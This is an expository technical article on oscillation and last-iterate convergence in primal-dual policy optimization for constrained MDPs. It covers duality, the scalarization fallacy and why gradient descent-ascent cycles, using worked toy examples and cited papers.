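# Oscillation and last-iterate convergence in primal-dual policy optimization

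## Constrained policy optimization as a two-player game

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Through trial and error, training shifts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) towards whatever brings more reward. Many tasks also have requirements that the designer does not want to trade away for reward. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) mentions a robot that has to run without putting too much torque on its joints. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a wireless network controller that has to maximize throughput while keeping average connectivity above a target rate.

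Primal-dual policy optimization handles constrained tasks with two coupled updates. One changes the policy to increase a weighted sum of reward and constraint terms. The other changes the weight on each constraint, called its multiplier, raising it while the policy violates the constraint and lowering it while the policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The method is popular and easy to implement, but the policy often swings between violating the constraint and giving up reward, so many convergence theorems cover only an average over all the policies seen in training. This oscillation is well documented and arises because the problem is a game between the policy and the multiplier.

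### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ with $0\le\gamma<1$, and a distribution $\rho$ over starting states. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. Its value is the expected discounted total of the rewards it collects:

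$$V_r^\pi(\rho)=\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a second function $u(s,a)$, the utility, and a threshold $b$. The utility has a value $V_u^\pi(\rho)$ of its own, built in the same way, and the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; V_r^\pi(\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_u^\pi(\rho)\ge b.$$

With rewards and utilities between 0 and 1, both values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. (A problem with several constraints has one utility, one threshold and one multiplier for each. Some papers, *ReLOAD* among them, write constraints as upper limits on a cost, which only flips signs.)

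The smallest interesting CMDP has one state and two actions, and the episode ends after a single action. Action A gives reward 1 and utility 0, and action B gives reward 0 and utility 1. Expected utility must be at least 1/2. A policy is a single number, the probability $p$ of choosing A, with expected reward $p$ and expected utility $1-p$. The constraint is therefore $p\le 1/2$, and the best policy is $p=1/2$. Szepesvári used the same problem, up to a constant in the reward, in his blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020).

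No deterministic policy does nearly as well. "Always A" violates the constraint by 1/2, and "always B" satisfies it but earns nothing. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Szepesvári concedes that it can be hard to get people to accept a randomized policy, because if a die decides what each visitor to a website sees, someone will ask who is accountable for the result. But forbidding randomization is worse in general. The best deterministic policy can fall short of the optimal reward by as much as the whole gap between the best and worst policies, and even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard.

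(The hardness proof in Szepesvári's post encodes the Hamiltonian cycle problem. States are the vertices of a graph, actions are its edges, and leaving one chosen vertex pays 1. A deterministic policy that starts there has value exactly $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ only if it returns after visiting all $N$ vertices once each, and two constraints can pin the value to that number.)

### The linear program underneath

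The value of a policy is an awkward function of its action probabilities, because an action taken now changes which states come later. A change of variables removes the awkwardness. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair,

$$d_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a),$$

where the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies sum to 1. Value is then a plain weighted sum, $(1-\gamma)V_r^\pi(\rho)=\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,d_\pi(s,a)$, and the same holds for the utility. Both are linear in $d_\pi$.

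A table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure exactly when visits balance at every state:

$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

The left side is the time spent in $s$, and the right side counts arrivals from the starting distribution and from other states. For any $d$ that satisfies this equation, the policy $\pi(a\mid s)=d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$ reproduces $d$. If $d$ puts no weight on a state, the policy can choose any action there. The CMDP is therefore a linear program that maximizes a linear function over a polytope, subject to one additional linear inequality.

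The geometry also explains why the coin flip is needed. The corners of the polytope are the deterministic policies, and a linear function over a polytope always has a maximum at some corner, so ordinary MDPs never need randomness. The constraint cuts through the polytope and creates new corners partway along its edges, which are random policies. In the two-action example, the polytope is the segment from $p=0$ to $p=1$, and the constraint cuts it in the middle.

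The linear program is used mainly in proofs, because it has a variable for every state-action pair and solving it requires the transition probabilities, which the agent usually does not know. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, give the usual reasons for searching over policies directly: the policy can be a neural network, its gradient can be estimated from simulated episodes, and the values of interest can be monitored during training.

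### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective with a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^\pi(\rho)+\lambda\,\big(V_u^\pi(\rho)-b\big).$$

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks $\lambda \ge 0$ to minimize $L$. If the policy satisfies the constraint, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda=0$, and $L$ equals the reward. If the policy violates the constraint, the opponent can drive $L$ to minus infinity by increasing $\lambda$ without bound. Maximizing $L$ over policies against this opponent is therefore equivalent to the original problem, with optimal value $V^\star$.

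If $\lambda$ is chosen first instead and the policy responds, the resulting value is the dual function $D(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$. It is never below $V^\star$, because the policy player can always respond with the optimal constrained policy, whose constraint term is non-negative. Under strong duality, $\min_\lambda D(\lambda)=V^\star$, so the order of play does not affect the value of the game.

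Strong duality for CMDPs needs the Slater condition that some policy $\bar\pi$ satisfies the constraint with a margin $\xi>0$, so $V_u^{\bar\pi}(\rho)-b\ge\xi$. One can check this by solving an ordinary MDP that maximizes utility alone. Duality results of this kind normally require a concave objective, but a CMDP's objective is not concave in the policy. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved strong duality without concavity in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), using the perturbation function $v(\tau)$, the best reward attainable when the threshold moves from $b$ to $b+\tau$.

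The proof uses occupancy measures. If we average the best occupancy measures for two values of $\tau$, the result still satisfies the flow-balance equations, meets the averaged threshold and earns the averaged reward, so $v$ is concave. There is therefore a line that touches $v$ at $\tau=0$ and lies on or above it everywhere, and the Slater condition ensures that the line isn't vertical. Call its slope $-\lambda^\star$. Any policy whose constraint surplus is $\tau$ earns at most $v(\tau)\le V^\star-\lambda^\star\tau$, which rearranges to $L(\pi,\lambda^\star)\le V^\star$. Hence $D(\lambda^\star)=V^\star$.

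The slope also shows that the multiplier is the rate at which the optimal reward falls as the required utility rises. In the two-action example, $v(\tau)=1/2-\tau$, so each extra unit of required utility reduces the optimal reward by one unit, and $\lambda^\star=1$.

A bound on this price follows in one line. The policy $\bar\pi$ is one possible response to $\lambda^\star$, so $V^\star=D(\lambda^\star)\ge V_r^{\bar\pi}(\rho)+\lambda^\star\xi$, and therefore

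$$\lambda^\star\le\frac{V^\star-V_r^{\bar\pi}(\rho)}{\xi}\le\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\xi}.$$

With "always B" as the strictly feasible policy, $\xi=1/2$ and the first bound gives $(1/2-0)/(1/2)=1$, which is exact. Algorithms use the bound to confine $\lambda$ to a finite interval. Because the bound divides by $\xi$, the multiplier can be very large when policies can only barely satisfy the constraint, and constants in convergence theorems grow with it.

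Ding and colleagues (2022) let the interval run to twice the bound, up to $2/((1-\gamma)\xi)$, because a policy that breaks the constraint can earn more than $V^\star$. This surplus reward can offset the violation in any measure that adds the two errors together. With $p=0.7$ in the example, the reward gap is $-0.2$ and the violation is $0.2$, so the errors sum to zero when the violation has weight 1 and to $0.2$ when it has weight 2. In general, surplus reward never exceeds $\lambda^\star$ times the violation, so if the weight $C$ is at least $2\lambda^\star$ and the weighted sum of errors is at most $\delta$, the violation is at most $2\delta/C$.

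In a robust CMDP, the policy has to do well under the worst of a set of transition models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) argues that strong duality may fail in this setting, leaving a gap between the primal and dual optimal values. Methods that rely on exchanging the max and min then lose their theoretical justification.

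### The update, read as play

The basic primal-dual method takes one gradient step for each variable. With policy parameters $\theta$, step sizes $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, and projections $\mathcal{P}$ that keep each variable in its allowed set,

$$\theta_{t+1}=\mathcal{P}_\Theta\big(\theta_t+\eta_1\nabla_\theta L(\pi_{\theta_t},\lambda_t)\big),\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\mathcal{P}_\Lambda\big(\lambda_t-\eta_2\,(V_u^{\pi_{\theta_t}}(\rho)-b)\big).$$

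This is gradient descent-ascent (GDA) on the Lagrangian, with ascent in the policy and descent in the multiplier. The bracketed term in the multiplier step is the constraint surplus, so when the constraint is violated, $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the violation.

A common variant replaces the policy step with a natural policy gradient (NPG) step, which rescales the gradient by the geometry of the policy's probability distributions. For a softmax policy with a separate parameter for every state-action pair, Ding and colleagues (2022) show that the NPG step reduces to a multiplication,

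$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta_1}{1-\gamma}\,A_L^{(t)}(s,a)\Big),$$

where $A_L^{(t)}(s,a)$ is the advantage: how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average behaviour in state $s$, counted in reward plus $\lambda_t$ times utility.

Both versions describe a zero-sum game, in which the policy player receives $L$ and the multiplier player pays it. A solution is a saddle point, a pair $(\pi^\star,\lambda^\star)$ from which neither player gains by moving alone:

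$$L(\pi,\lambda^\star)\le L(\pi^\star,\lambda^\star)\le L(\pi^\star,\lambda)\quad\text{for all }\pi\text{ and all }\lambda\ge 0.$$

Strong duality and a finite $\lambda^\star$ guarantee that a saddle point exists. In the two-action example, the Lagrangian is $L=p+\lambda(1/2-p)$, and a few of its values illustrate the saddle point.

| Policy | Reward | Constraint surplus | $L$ at $\lambda=1/2$ | $L$ at $\lambda=1$ | $L$ at $\lambda=2$ |
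|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0$ (always B) | 0 | +1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $p=1/2$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $p=1$ (always A) | 1 | −1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

The payoff is constant along the row for $p=1/2$, so changing $\lambda$ cannot lower it, and constant down the column for $\lambda=1$, so changing the policy cannot raise it. The saddle point is therefore $p=1/2$, $\lambda=1$.

Measuring each variable from its solution, with $x=p-1/2$ and $y=\lambda-1$, turns the Lagrangian into

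$$L=\tfrac12-xy.$$

Away from the edges of the allowed sets, the basic update becomes $x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta_1y_t$ and $y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta_2x_t$. Each variable's step depends only on the other's distance from the solution, which makes the iterates rotate.

### The scalarization fallacy

Duality suggests a shortcut in which one could first find the optimal Lagrange multiplier $\lambda^\star$, a convex problem in one variable, and then train an ordinary agent on the combined reward $r+\lambda^\star u$. This would remove the constraint, so any unconstrained algorithm would apply.

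The shortcut fails in the example because no fixed weight singles out the coin flip. At $\lambda=1$ the combined reward is 1 for both actions, so every $p$ is optimal, including both policies that fail the original problem. For any $\lambda<1$ the unique best response is "always A", and for any $\lambda>1$ it is "always B".

For any fixed $\lambda$, the combined problem is an ordinary MDP and so has a deterministic solution. If every solution of the CMDP is random, a solver for the combined problem can return a deterministic policy that solves the combined problem but not the CMDP. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) write in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the optimal constrained policies are always among the maximizers of $L(\cdot,\lambda^\star)$, but that the maximizers may include many others.

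Their own example is a patrol with two constraints. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it may stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two permitted moves with equal probability solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. The optimal multipliers are both 1. With those weights the agent collects the same reward in every location, so every policy maximizes the weighted reward, and finding the right one is as hard as the original problem.

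Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect this problem to be widespread outside toy examples, because CMDPs often have stochastic optimal policies, whereas MDPs always have a deterministic one. It does not occur when the maximizer at $\lambda^\star$ is unique, since that maximizer must be the constrained optimum. Moskovitz and colleagues add that when the threshold is close to the highest or lowest value any policy can reach, one of the reward functions dominates and a fixed combination does nearly as well. In the two-action example, "always A" is correct if the threshold is 0. The problem is therefore limited to constraints that force a compromise, as those used in practice presumably do.

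Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy has an average payoff of zero against an opponent who plays uniformly at random, but only the uniform strategy is safe against an opponent who can adapt. Similarly, the right policy in a CMDP must maximize $L$ at $\lambda^\star$, and it must also ensure that no change in the multiplier can lower $L$. In the example, every $p$ maximizes $L$ at $\lambda=1$, and the second condition fixes $p=1/2$.

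The flat column in the table corresponds to a kink in the dual function. In the example, $D(\lambda)$ is the larger of $1-\lambda/2$ and $\lambda/2$, a V with its lowest point at $\lambda=1$. Lu and colleagues identify this non-differentiability, which arises when several policies maximize $L$ at the same $\lambda$, as a key obstacle to gradient descent on the dual function.

### How the game differs from a matrix game

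The literature on zero-sum games contains many algorithms whose iterates converge. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) name three structural features that prevent those results from applying directly to constrained MDPs.

One player chooses a stochastic policy, which changes the transitions and hence the states the agent visits. The other affects only the payoff, by picking a number from an interval. In a typical two-player Markov game, by contrast, both players choose actions in every state.

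The payoff is not concave in the policy. Consider an undiscounted episode of at most two steps. The agent continues with probability $p_1$ in the first state and $p_2$ in the second, and otherwise stops. Continuing twice gives reward 1, and stopping in either state gives utility 1. The expected reward is then $p_1p_2$, which is 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at $(1,1)$ but only $1/4$ halfway between them, where a concave function would be at least $1/2$. The feasible set can also be non-convex. If expected utility must be at least $0.8$, then $p_1p_2\le 0.2$, so the policies $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are feasible but their average $(1/2,1/2)$ is not.

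Averaging the occupancy measures instead of the probabilities avoids the problem. The agent reaches the second state only under $(1,0)$, and it stops there, so the averaged measure belongs to the policy $(1/2,0)$, which is feasible. The game is bilinear in occupancy measures, and Moskovitz and colleagues analyse it in that form. Ding and colleagues (2023) call this approach indirect, since practical reinforcement learning follows gradients of the policy.

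Finally, there may be no single policy that is optimal from every starting state. Ding and colleagues (2023) show this with a two-state example from Szepesvári. In the left state, the agent can stay, for reward 0 and utility 0, or move right, for reward 1 and utility −1. The right state always gives reward 1 and utility 1. Only the first step counts ($\gamma=0$), and expected utility must not be negative. Let $\rho$ be the probability of starting on the left and $q$ the probability of staying there. Only moving right gives negative utility, which starts on the right must offset, so the optimal $q$ is $(2\rho-1)/\rho$ for $\rho\ge 1/2$. The optimal policy in the left state therefore depends on how often the agent starts there. If it starts there half the time, it should always move right. If it starts there three quarters of the time, it should stay with probability $2/3$, and if it always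 starts there, it should always stay.

In an ordinary MDP, a single policy is optimal from every starting state, and an algorithm can improve it state by state. Shakerinava et al. (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, find that optimal policies keep many desirable properties of the ordinary case when objectives are strictly ranked by priority, but not under CMDP constraints. Convergence proofs for two-player Markov games can split the problem into a small matrix game at each state and show progress in each one separately. A CMDP cannot be split this way because its constraint ties together the behaviour in all states through the starting distribution, so a proof has to track the whole policy's distance to the saddle point.

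## Why simultaneous gradient steps circle the solution

In the two-action example, each step changes the policy's error $x=p-1/2$ in proportion to the multiplier's error $y=\lambda-1$, and the other way round. As the step size goes to zero, the two updates become a pair of differential equations,

$$x'=-y,\qquad y'=x.$$

The squared distance to the solution, $x^2+y^2$, has derivative $2xx'+2yy'=-2xy+2xy=0$, so it stays constant. The path is the circle $x=r\cos t$, $y=r\sin t$, which closes after $2\pi$ units of time.

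An actual algorithm takes finite steps. With the same step size $\eta$ for both players and both updates computed from the old values, the cross terms cancel again, but something is left over:

$$(x-\eta y)^2+(y+\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

The distance therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ at every step. Each step moves along the tangent to a circle around the solution, so it ends outside that circle. *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (De Montbrun and Renault, 2022) does this calculation for the payoff $xy$ and concludes that the iterates go to infinity from any start except the solution. At $\eta=0.1$, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step and doubles in about 139 steps, a little over two turns.

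Here is the first turn at $\eta=0.1$, for a run that starts with the correct multiplier and a policy that picks A slightly too often.

| Step | $p$ | $\lambda$ | Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 1.000 | violated | rising |
| 16 | 0.497 | 1.108 | just met | near its peak |
| 32 | 0.383 | 0.994 | met with room to spare | falling |
| 47 | 0.496 | 0.874 | just met | near its lowest |
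| 63 | 0.637 | 0.999 | violated by more than at the start | rising |

At step 0 both actions have the same Lagrangian reward, so the first update leaves $p$ unchanged, while the constraint violation raises $\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 1, action B has the higher Lagrangian reward and $p$ falls. By step 16 the policy is almost exactly right, but $\lambda$ is now too high, so $p$ keeps falling. The policy then has more utility than the constraint requires, which brings $\lambda$ back down. $\lambda$ reaches 1 around step 32, when $p$ is at its lowest, and keeps falling until $p$ has risen back to the constraint threshold. By then action A has the higher Lagrangian reward, so $p$ keeps rising and the policy violates the constraint again.

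The multiplier lags the violation by a quarter of a cycle because it is a running sum of past violations. It rises as long as any violation remains, so it peaks only when the violation reaches zero. At least one of the policy and the multiplier is always away from its solution value, and its error moves the other.

The cycle is easy to miss in published learning curves. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Averaged over several runs, learning looked stable, but a single run swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. (Runs at different points of the cycle cancel in an average.)

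### The general cause

In vector form, with $z=(x,y)$, the example reads $z'=Mz$ with

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $M$ is skew-symmetric, meaning $M^\top=-M$. It follows that $z\cdot Mz=0$ for every $z$, so the velocity is always perpendicular to the line from the iterate to the solution and has no inward component. The eigenvalues of $M$ are $\pm i$, which correspond to rotation; decay would require a negative real part.

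For a general Lagrangian, the matrix that governs motion near a saddle point is the Jacobian of the two players' gradients,

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}L&\nabla^2_{\theta\lambda}L\\-\nabla^2_{\lambda\theta}L&-\nabla^2_{\lambda\lambda}L\end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal blocks have opposite signs because one player climbs $L$ while the other descends it. These blocks form the skew-symmetric part of $J$, which rotates the iterates. The diagonal blocks hold each player's own curvature, and only they can pull the iterates toward the solution. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, call a game purely adversarial if all the eigenvalues are imaginary and purely cooperative if they are all real with the sign that gives decay, and most games lie between the two.

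A CMDP lies at the adversarial end. Its Lagrangian is always linear in $\lambda$, so the lower-right block is zero. The Lagrangian is also linear in the occupancy measure, so the upper-left block is zero in those coordinates.

A gradient step of size $\eta$ turns an eigenvalue $\mu$ of $J$ into $1+\eta\mu$, and the iterates converge only if every such number has magnitude below 1. For $\mu=-a\pm i\omega$, the squared magnitude is $(1-\eta a)^2+\eta^2\omega^2$, which is below 1 when $\eta<2a/(a^2+\omega^2)$. With no damping ($a=0$), no positive step size meets this condition. With small damping, the iterates can converge, but slowly, because even the best step size multiplies the distance to the solution by $\omega/\sqrt{a^2+\omega^2}$ per step. For $a=0.1$ and $\omega=1$, the best step size is about 0.1, and the distance halves every 139 steps.

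With several constraints, the off-diagonal block has several singular values $\sigma$, each measuring how strongly one direction of policy change is coupled to one direction of multiplier change. Each coupled pair rotates at its own speed. Zhang and Yu (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, work out the eigenvalues of the simultaneous update from

$$(\mu-1)^2+\eta_1\eta_2\sigma^2=0.$$

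The roots are $1\pm i\sigma\sqrt{\eta_1\eta_2}$, always outside the unit circle, and the most strongly coupled pair spirals out fastest.

A smaller step size makes the spiral tighter but doesn't reverse it. Doubling the distance takes about $2\ln 2/\eta^2$ steps, so at $\eta=0.01$ it takes roughly 13,900 steps and 22 turns. Shrinking the step size during training doesn't reverse the spiral either, because each step multiplies the squared distance by $1+\eta_t^2$, which is never below 1. A schedule that shrinks fast enough can stop the growth, but then the iterates stay on the circle they have reached. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, credit Bailey and Piliouras (2018) with showing more generally that a family of simultaneous algorithms, including gradient descent and multiplicative weights, moves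 away from the equilibrium in zero-sum games even if the players use different or shrinking step sizes.

The differential equation alone would not have revealed the outward drift. Chavdarova, Jordan and Zampetakis (2021), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations*, point out that gradient descent-ascent and its convergent relatives, such as the extragradient method, all reduce to the same equation as the step size goes to zero. They therefore keep the next term in the expansion. For gradient descent-ascent this gives

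$$\tfrac{\eta}{2}z''+z'=Jz.$$

The extra term acts like mass, and a particle with mass on a circular path drifts outwards unless something pulls it in. Here the distance from the solution grows at a relative rate of about $\eta/2$ per unit of time. One step covers $\eta$ units of time, so the distance grows by a factor of about $1+\eta^2/2$ per step, which agrees with $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ for small $\eta$.

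### Taking turns

Suppose the policy moves first and the multiplier then responds to the new policy:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_{t+1}.$$

The second equation now uses $x_{t+1}$ where the simultaneous version uses $x_t$, and this change alone stops the outward spiral. The quantity $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ now stays exactly constant. To check this, we can write its new value as $x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}(y_{t+1}-\eta x_{t+1})$, where the bracket equals $y_t$. Substituting for $y_{t+1}$ gives $x_{t+1}(x_{t+1}+\eta y_t)+y_t^2$, where the bracket equals $x_t$. Substituting for the remaining $x_{t+1}$ gives the old value, $x_t^2+y_t^2-\eta x_ty_t$.

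The iterates therefore stay on an ellipse. At $\eta=0.1$, its long axis is about 5% longer than its short one. In a run that starts at $p=0.6$ and $\lambda=1$, the value of $p$ keeps swinging between roughly 0.6 and 0.4 forever.

Bailey and colleagues prove the general version for bilinear zero-sum games with payoff matrix $A$, no limits on either player's strategy and fixed step sizes. Their conserved quantity is

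$$\frac{\|x_1\|^2}{\eta_1}+\frac{\|x_2\|^2}{\eta_2}+\langle x_1,Ax_2\rangle.$$

If $\sqrt{\eta_1\eta_2}$ is below $2/\|A\|$, this keeps both strategies bounded, and also keeps them at least a fixed distance from the equilibrium unless they start there. (The paper allows equality as well, but its bound is then empty. In the example with $\eta_1=\eta_2=2$, the policy's error goes 0.1, 0.1, −0.3, 0.5 and keeps growing.)

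They then show that the orbits are recurrent, which means that from almost every starting point the iterates return arbitrarily close to the start infinitely often. The proof uses Poincaré's recurrence theorem, which applies to any map that preserves volume and keeps its orbits bounded. Alternating play preserves volume because each half-step is a shear, which shifts one player's strategy by an amount that depends only on the other's. A simultaneous step in the example multiplies areas by $1+\eta^2$ instead.

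The outward drift comes entirely from the multiplier using a policy value that is one step old, and more delay makes it worse. If the multiplier uses the constraint value from $k$ steps back, expanding the eigenvalues for small $\eta$ gives growth of about $k\eta^2/2$ per step. Here $k=0$ is alternating play and $k=1$ is simultaneous play. An agent that estimates its constraint value from old episodes should therefore spiral out faster than one that uses fresh episodes.

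Bailey and colleagues note that alternating updates are common in training neural networks because they don't need extra memory for the old parameters. Alternating the updates also removes the drift, so any cycle that persists is bounded.

### Unequal step sizes

Many primal-dual implementations give the multiplier a much smaller step size than the policy. Rescaling the variables shows what this does to the cycle. With $X=x/\sqrt{\eta_1}$ and $Y=y/\sqrt{\eta_2}$, the simultaneous update becomes

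$$X_{t+1}=X_t-hY_t,\qquad Y_{t+1}=Y_t+hX_t,\qquad h=\sqrt{\eta_1\eta_2}.$$

The rescaled update is the equal-step update with step size $h=\sqrt{\eta_1\eta_2}$. One turn takes about $2\pi/\sqrt{\eta_1\eta_2}$ steps, and the rescaled distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta_1\eta_2}$ per step. Zhang and Yu describe this as a scaling symmetry, in which multiplying one step size and dividing the other by the same number leaves the convergence behaviour unchanged.

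The ratio of the step sizes affects the shape of the cycle. With $\eta_1=0.1$ and $\eta_2=0.001$, a cycle takes about 630 steps, and the swing in $p$ is ten times the swing in $\lambda$. Swapping the two step sizes keeps the period the same but makes the swing in $\lambda$ ten times the swing in $p$. When the multiplier is slow, the $\lambda$ curve therefore looks smooth while the policy still swings widely. The cycle is also longer, so a training run that ends before the first cycle is complete can appear to have converged.

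The usual reason for updating the multiplier slowly is to give the policy time to reach its best response between multiplier steps. In the example, this best response jumps from "always A" to "always B" as $\lambda$ passes 1, so being close to it doesn't help.

### Limits on the policy and the multiplier

The algebra so far ignores the projections that keep $p$ between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ non-negative. In continuous time, a path that reaches $p=1$ while $\lambda$ is below 1 stays at that edge, because A is still the better action at that $\lambda$. The violation raises $\lambda$ at a steady rate, and the path leaves the edge when $\lambda$ reaches 1, at a distance of $1/2$ from the solution. It then follows the circle of radius $1/2$, which touches $p=0$ and $p=1$ but does not cross them, so projection no longer changes the path. Projection therefore shrinks an orbit only until it fits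 within the limits, and the oscillation then continues undamped. A run that starts at $p=1/2$ and $\lambda=0$ ends up on this circle, alternating between "always A" and "always B".

Finite simultaneous steps produce much the same cycle even from a good start. The run in the table reaches the boundary $p=0$ after about 340 steps. From then on, $p$ cycles over its full range, while $\lambda$ moves between about 0.46 and 1.54.

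The limit $\lambda\ge 0$ helps more when satisfying the constraint sacrifices little reward. Suppose action A has a reward of only 0.1, so that $\lambda^\star=0.1$. While the policy is more cautious than the constraint requires, the multiplier falls to zero and stays there until the policy returns to the threshold. The path then leaves $\lambda=0$ only 0.1 from the solution, and in continuous time $p$ stays between 0.4 and 0.6 afterwards. If the constraint does not bind, then $\lambda^\star=0$, the multiplier settles at zero and the cycle disappears.

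### Multiplicative updates

The natural policy gradient multiplies action probabilities instead of adding to them. In the example, A's combined reward exceeds B's by $1-\lambda=-y$, so the update multiplies the odds of choosing A by $e^{-\eta y}$. In continuous time this is

$$p'=-p(1-p)\,y,\qquad y'=x.$$

The natural measure of distance for this update is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the solution $p^\star=1/2$ to the current policy,

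$$\mathrm{KL}(p^\star,p)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{p}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{1-p}.$$

The rate of change of $\mathrm{KL}(p^\star,p)$ is $p'x/(p(1-p))=-xy$, and that of $y^2/2$ is $xy$. The sum $E=\mathrm{KL}(p^\star,p)+y^2/2$ is therefore constant, and the orbits are again closed, though no longer circles. They never reach $p=0$ or $p=1$, where the divergence is infinite. A run that starts at $p=1/2$ and $\lambda=0$ has $E=1/2$ and swings between about $p=0.10$ and $p=0.90$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 2. Small cycles take twice as long as under the plain gradient because the factor $p(1-p)$ is about $1/4$ near the solution.

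With finite simultaneous steps, $E$ goes up. The terms in $xy$ cancel as before, and what remains is

$$E_{t+1}-E_t=\ln\sum_a \pi_t(a)\,e^{\eta(g_a-\bar g)}+\tfrac12\eta^2x_t^2,$$

where $g_a$ is the combined reward of action $a$ and $\bar g$ is its average under the current policy. The logarithm is never negative, by Jensen's inequality, so no step can reduce $E$. Fasoulakis, Pantazis and colleagues (2021), in *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, plotted the KL divergence for a random game with ten actions per player and a step size of 0.1. The plain multiplicative update failed to converge, and they add that a smaller step size would not fix it.

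The circle and the KL orbit are two cases of one theorem. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies players who add up the payoff each action would have earned so far and choose the mixed strategy that maximizes the expected total minus a convex penalty. An entropy penalty produces the multiplicative update, and a quadratic penalty produces a form of projected gradient. In continuous time, if a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, almost every path is recurrent, whichever penalties the players choose.

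Their proof has the same two parts as the one for alternating play. First, the flow of accumulated payoffs preserves volume because a player's payoffs do not depend on that player's own strategy. Second, the flow conserves a quantity that measures the players' combined distance from equilibrium in the geometry of their penalties. At an equilibrium where everyone uses every action, all of a player's actions earn the same payoff. A player who deviates against an opponent playing the equilibrium strategy therefore neither gains nor loses, so the quantity's rate of change is zero.

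The theorem applies to the two-action example if $\lambda$ has an upper limit. If $\lambda$ must lie between 0 and 2, each value is a mixture of those two extremes. The Lagrangian is then 1 for A with $\lambda = 0$ and for B with $\lambda = 2$, and 0 for A with $\lambda = 2$ and for B with $\lambda = 0$. These are the payoffs of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The theorem does not apply as directly to constrained problems in general, because it assumes that each player has a finite list of actions and that there are no states. The first assumption excludes an unbounded multiplier, and the second excludes policy gradients in an MDP where actions affect what happens later.

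### Sources of damping in a larger problem

Mertikopoulos and colleagues also treat games in which some actions are not part of any equilibrium. The probability of playing those actions tends to zero, and play then cycles among the rest. If each player uses a single action in the only equilibrium, play converges.

A typical CMDP with one binding constraint should behave similarly, though the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. The constraint creates its new corner on an edge of the occupancy polytope, and the ends of that edge are normally deterministic policies that differ in one state. In that state the policy has to mix two actions, as in the two-action example. In every other state one action is strictly better at $\lambda^\star$, and the policy can settle on it. In a large problem, the policy can therefore settle in most states and keep oscillating in that one state.

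At $\lambda^\star$ the two actions are equally good, so $L$ is flat in the mixing probability. Representing that probability with a softmax or a network only changes the coordinates, which does not give a flat function any curvature.

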